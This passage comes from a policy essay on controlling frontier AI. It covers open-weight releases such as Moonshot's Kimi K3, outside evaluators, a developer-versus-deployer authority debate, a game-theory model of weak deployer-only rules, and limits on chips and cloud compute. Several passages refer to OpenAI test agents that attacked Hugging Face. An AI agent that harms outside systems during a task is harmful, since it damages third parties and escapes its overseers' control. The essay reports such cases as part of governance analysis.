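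The law could supply some of that power, as Amodei has argued since June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds embedded evaluators to the things legislation should require. Such a law would prevent a company from ending the evaluators' access because it disliked their findings.

Evaluators with the access METR now has at Anthropic could have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July, but not reversed it. METR later asked OpenAI to let it study internal incidents, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example, but OpenAI first agreed to an assessment that covers a single training run.

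## Open-weight models, deployers and suppliers of computing power

Evaluators, regulators and courts mostly try to influence a developer that can still change its model or switch it off. A developer gives up that ability when it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. After that, the remaining control lies with the organizations that use the model and the companies that supply the computing power.

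### Kimi K3 from launch to download

Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, launched its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. For about two weeks, K3 ran only on servers that Moonshot controlled, so Moonshot had the same power over it that Anthropic has over Claude. It could refuse a customer, add a filter or shut the model down. When K3 drew more visitors than expected, Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. It did this to manage capacity, but it could have limited access in the same way for safety reasons.

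On 27 July Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face. Before then, Moonshot could have withheld them, the Chinese authorities could presumably have forbidden their release, and Hugging Face could have declined to host them.

Developers sometimes change their minds about publishing weights, and commercial interests can lead them to keep a model closed as well as to open one. In August the Chinese company Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in its top range to be open. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that three months later Alibaba offered the successor, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by subscription and gave no plan for publishing it. The article explains this as a way to tie customers to Alibaba's other products.

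After Moonshot released K3's weights, it could control the model's use only through the licence. The licence requires any business that sells access to language models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot could sue a large hosting company that ignored this requirement, but it could not find a criminal group that did so. If someone discovered a serious flaw in K3, Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

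Governments also struggle to control a model once its weights are published. White House officials accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips to train its open-weight model K3, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's outputs. Moonshot had not publicly responded when Digital Trends covered the release in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Some American officials threatened sanctions, and China's commerce ministry said the threats had no factual or legal basis. Sanctions might deter Moonshot from publishing its next model, but they would not remove K3 from anyone's servers. A letter urged Washington not to impose sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, and within days about 50 companies had backed it, including OpenAI and Google but not Amazon or Anthropic.

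Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that a model with published weights "exists permanently, beyond anyone's power to withdraw". This is true of the weights, but somebody still has to run them. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so a user needs at least 18 data centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the model. Digital Trends therefore expects cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale.

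Most people will reach Moonshot's K3 through a company that a government can identify. The Indian Express cites data suggesting that American businesses account for 30 to 46 per cent of enterprise use of Chinese open-weight models through gateways such as OpenRouter. An American regulator can set rules for American hosts and their customers, even though it cannot send an examiner to Moonshot. Those rules would not reach a foreign intelligence service or anyone else who runs the model on their own servers.

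In the small model of the ranking problem, publishing an AI model's weights brings *d*, the share of failures that outsiders can see, close to 1, because anyone can test the AI model. It also brings *c*, the chance that outsiders can stop a failure they see, close to zero for the AI model as a whole.

### How far open-weight models trail

K3 was far behind frontier models at hacking in an independent British test, although its benchmark scores had suggested that Chinese developers had nearly caught up. The Decoder reports that it was also far behind in mathematics. Both weaknesses may be signs of distillation, which can train a model to match its teacher on common tasks without giving it the same underlying ability.

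By late November Moonshot had published the full weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. It scored 47 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives these figures along with several estimates of the delay:

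- In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier.
- Epoch AI, a research group, found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, and Claude Opus 5.5.
- With tighter controls on chips and distillation, the gap could now be as long as nine months.

A recent change to the index's scoring method lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat, which may explain part of their apparent decline since the summer.

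The gap also depends on whether the models can use tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search and run code, DeepSeek's model scored 63.9 and Opus 5 scored 63.6, according to OhmyNews, though Opus 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. An attacker would use every tool available, so the scores with tools are more relevant to safety.

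The case for making the developer firm the main unit of control fails for a model like K3, because even a perfect board at Moonshot or OpenAI could do nothing about the copies people already have. The case may still hold for systems more capable than K3. If the most dangerous abilities appear first inside a few companies that keep their weights secret, those companies decide when anyone else gets them, at least until competitors catch up.

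Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If open-weight models trailed it by six to nine months in hacking, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by sometime between late August and late November. The British test suggests that the delay is longer for hacking than for other skills. Anthropic committed $100 million to help its launch partners use that time to repair their systems. The benefit of a developer's restraint therefore depends on how much defenders can do before somebody publishes an equivalent model.

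Closed developers can lengthen the delay by making their models harder to copy. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and hiding a model's written reasoning also helps. But outside evaluators want to read that reasoning. Letting a team such as METR's read it inside the company, without making it public, is a sensible way to deal with this conflict.

The gap also limits how far American companies can slow down. Dario Amodei writes that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. A nine-month lead would not cover the year or two he had hoped to gain. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. For a year, evaluations had consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people kept describing China as about to catch up. Qian thinks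 this anxiety, more than the measured gap, will keep postponing any slowdown. That is a fair criticism of anyone who promises to slow down once the lead is big enough but won't say how big.

### Final authority for the deployer

A hospital that runs K3 on its own servers has no developer to consult when the model is about to do something risky. Wang thinks the hospital should have the final say even if it uses a closed model that the developer watches closely.

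In one of Wang's examples, an AI agent is about to change a setting in a company's payment system. The developer sees a command, while the company knows how much money passes through the system, whether engineers can reverse the change, and whether it needs a manager's approval. In another, a contractor asks an agent for extra access during an emergency. A developer can train the agent to be cautious, but it can't know who in the company has the right to grant the exception.

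Wang argues that whoever authorizes an action and bears its legal, operational and commercial consequences should decide whether it happens. If the developer decided instead, it would have "authority without consequence". Wang compares control by the developer with control by the deployer on six criteria. The deployer does better on five, including knowledge of the context and the ability to keep one set of records when a company uses several suppliers' models. The developer does better only at seeing dangers at the frontier. Wang chose the criteria, so the five-to-one result is not decisive.

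Wang makes a large concession on the one criterion where the developer does better, accepting that the developer, or another authority above the deployer, should decide whether to release a dangerous capability, scale it up or connect it to dangerous tools. A developer may even deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment. If an action raises concerns for both the developer and the deployer, both should have to agree. For instance, if a laboratory wants an agent to order genetic material, the developer could decide whether the model may help with such orders at all, and the laboratory could decide whether to place this particular order.

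This division is persuasive for ordinary business decisions, though less so when the harm falls mostly on people other than the deployer. A bank that sends money to the wrong account loses the money, but if a chemical plant lets an agent open the wrong valve, its neighbours may suffer most. A criminal who deploys K3 bears almost none of the harm. In such cases, the deployer has the same weak incentive to prevent harm as a developer whose accident would cost more than the company is worth.

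After publishing K3 on 27 July, Moonshot could no longer exercise the upstream control that Wang would leave with developers, so every safeguard on the model depended on whoever was running it. When a laboratory uses its own model internally, the developer and deployer are the same company. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody with a separate interest had to agree before the tests resumed. Wang is writing about businesses that use AI, not about laboratories, but the case for making the developer firm the main unit of control is strongest for internal deployment.

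### Why a weak rule on deployers can backfire

Wang wants developers to keep strong duties, but a legislature that followed only Wang's argument about deployers might put all of its safety rules on deployers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this could make AI products less safe than having no rules.

Their game has two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream company adapts it for a particular market, such as medicine. Play goes in this order:

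1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, *θ*G, for the finished product, *θ*D, or for both.
2. The developer invests, bringing the model to performance *α*₀ and safety *β*₀.
3. The downstream company adds its own investment, bringing the product to performance *α*₁ and safety *β*₁.
4. The product earns revenue. The developer takes a share *δ*, and the downstream company takes the rest.

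Either company may also drop out, in which case both get nothing. The simplest version ignores performance. Customers pay an amount *r* for each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the companies' costs:

Developer's profit = *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Downstream company's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

The squares mean that each improvement costs more than the one before.

If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue evenly, then without regulation each company adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. Each company therefore adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

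Now suppose the regulator requires finished products to reach 0.4. Products already reach 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the rule, the downstream company would add only 0.25, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. With the rule, the downstream company has to reach 0.4 by itself or leave the market, and it stays because it can still make a profit of 0.04. The developer then collects half the revenue at no cost, for a profit of 0.2, which is more than it made before the rule. It therefore invests nothing, and total safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

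With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety if it applies only to the downstream company. The paper's example uses a floor of 0.49, and the loss is correspondingly small. The table's first and fourth rows are worked examples from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Rule | Developer invests | Downstream company adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
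|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Model must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

Laufer and colleagues compare the developer's work to a base camp from which the downstream company climbs. If the law requires the downstream company to reach a minimum level of safety, the developer can invest less in safety itself. They prove that in their full model, with quadratic costs, some weak minimum for the downstream company backfires whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, letting the companies negotiate how to split revenue did not prevent this. A rule that applies only to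 the developer never backfires in their model.

Regulating both companies can leave everyone better off, as in the fourth row. Each company would gain if both invested more, but without a rule the downstream company would break such an agreement once the developer had invested. A law makes the downstream company's promise credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. Firms A and B would similarly have both gained from an enforceable agreement to slow down.

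In the last row, a strict rule on the downstream company alone produces as much safety as rules on both, but it takes all of that company's profit, and any further cost would drive it out of the market. The danger therefore comes from rules that are both weak and aimed only at deployers. A law that covered only uses of AI and required little more than companies already do would fit that description. The three state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models do not fit it, because they put duties on developers.

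Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the game does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether legislators should use audits, taxes or liability. It mostly has one developer and one downstream company, so neither can lose customers to a safer competitor. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and that nobody cheats. Companies in the game invest in safety because customers pay for it, but the victims of a real catastrophe may not be customers. The game also leaves out internal deployment, because a product can do harm only after both companies have worked on it.

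The game fits open-weight models badly too. It assumes that a downstream company can only add to safety, but Laufer and colleagues note research showing that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially when the weights are open. A developer that gives its model away also earns no share of the revenue (*δ* = 0). In the game, such a developer invests nothing in safety, so a weak rule on deployers cannot make it invest less. Moonshot's share may be above zero because its licence lets it negotiate with large hosting companies, but it earns nothing from most people who download K3.

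### What chipmakers and cloud companies can stop

All developers and deployers need chips. Just Security calls computing power the most promising means of democratic control because it is the most physical. Only a handful of companies can supply the chips for frontier models. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC and Samsung manufacture advanced chips, and ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Developers get much of their computing power from a few cloud companies.

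The article proposes that governments license training runs above a certain size and let developers use the largest clusters only after they have assessed the risks. It also recommends a power to pause releases, and counts it as an advantage that this power doesn't restrict training. That is in tension with the case for controlling access to chips, which is useful mainly because developers need chips before they have a model, when regulators, courts and customers know least. A power that applies only from release loses that benefit.

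| Who holds the gate | What they can see | What they can stop | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Orders and buyers | Future deliveries | Chips they have already sold |
| Cloud companies | Customers, and how many chips they rent for how long | Training or use on their own machines | Developers with their own data centres |
| Governments that license exports | Licence applications and suppliers' reports | Sales abroad, and some rentals | Training at home, and foreign-made chips |

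A cloud company can estimate the most compute a customer could use for training without looking at the customer's code. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the customer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the total is 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or about 10^25 operations. To reach the American states' threshold of 10^26 in the same time, the customer would need 100,000 chips, and any cloud company would notice an order that large.

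A cloud company's bill does not show whether a developer used the chips to train one model, train ten, or answer customers' questions. A developer can also divide its work among several suppliers. Even a perfect count of operations would not reveal whether the model lies to its developer or breaks into other people's computers. To find that out, the cloud company would need an evaluator's report or a warning from the government.

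Unlike most outsiders, a cloud company could act without the developer's help because it controls the machines, but it would have strong reasons not to. Anthropic is a very large customer of its cloud suppliers, and some of them are also its investors. No supplier cut off a developer to make AI safer in any of the disputes over OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon reported the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the June shutdown, so a supplier's knowledge may be more useful than its power to cut off service. A legal duty to cut off unlicensed training runs would change a supplier's incentives, because it would lose no business to competitors that had to do the same.

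### Export controls and falling compute needs

Governments have used the chip supply mainly to hold back China. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which responded in part by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals in 2026. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, had postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. The controls seem to have had an effect, but closed developers were also making distillation harder, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

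The controls also encourage Chinese companies to find other suppliers. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If it succeeds, American officials will lose some influence over it and Chinese officials will gain some. Moonshot's K3 also raises doubts about how well the controls work. Either Moonshot trained it on restricted Nvidia chips, as the White House alleges, and the controls failed to prevent that, or the company came fairly close to the frontier without those chips.

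These export controls also set no safety standard. They slow a careful Chinese developer as much as a reckless one, and they don't affect how American companies test their models. An article in Just Security proposes using the same leverage within the United States, where it could come with conditions about risk. The article cites Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who regards export controls as a way to gain time for regulation because technology eventually spreads past any chokepoint.

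Part of the reason is that developers learn to do more with fewer chips. Moonshot says K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power as its predecessor, Kimi K2. If that means a developer can match an older result with 40 per cent of the computing power, a run that once took 10,000 chips now takes 4,000. Another improvement of the same size would reduce that to 1,600, few enough for the developer to pass as an ordinary business customer. A government could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then have to inspect more and more companies that pose no danger.

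Running a model is also getting easier. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them at a time, so the main obstacle to running it is memory. Tencent has compressed a translation model to 440 megabytes, small enough to work on a phone without an internet connection, so no cloud company could stop anyone from using it.

As training becomes more efficient, the companies at the frontier tend to use the computing power they save to build better models, so they still need enormous numbers of chips. Controls on computing power therefore constrain OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest competitors most, and weaken as others become able to reproduce their results with fewer chips. Like a developer's own restraint, these controls mostly delay the point at which others reach the same capabilities.

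Regulating suppliers of computing power would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A threshold for large training runs would not have singled out a test with about 1,200 agents, and a cloud company hosting the agents would have seen a customer using chips that the customer had paid for. The cloud company could have cut the agents off within minutes, but only if someone at OpenAI had understood the problem and alerted the company.
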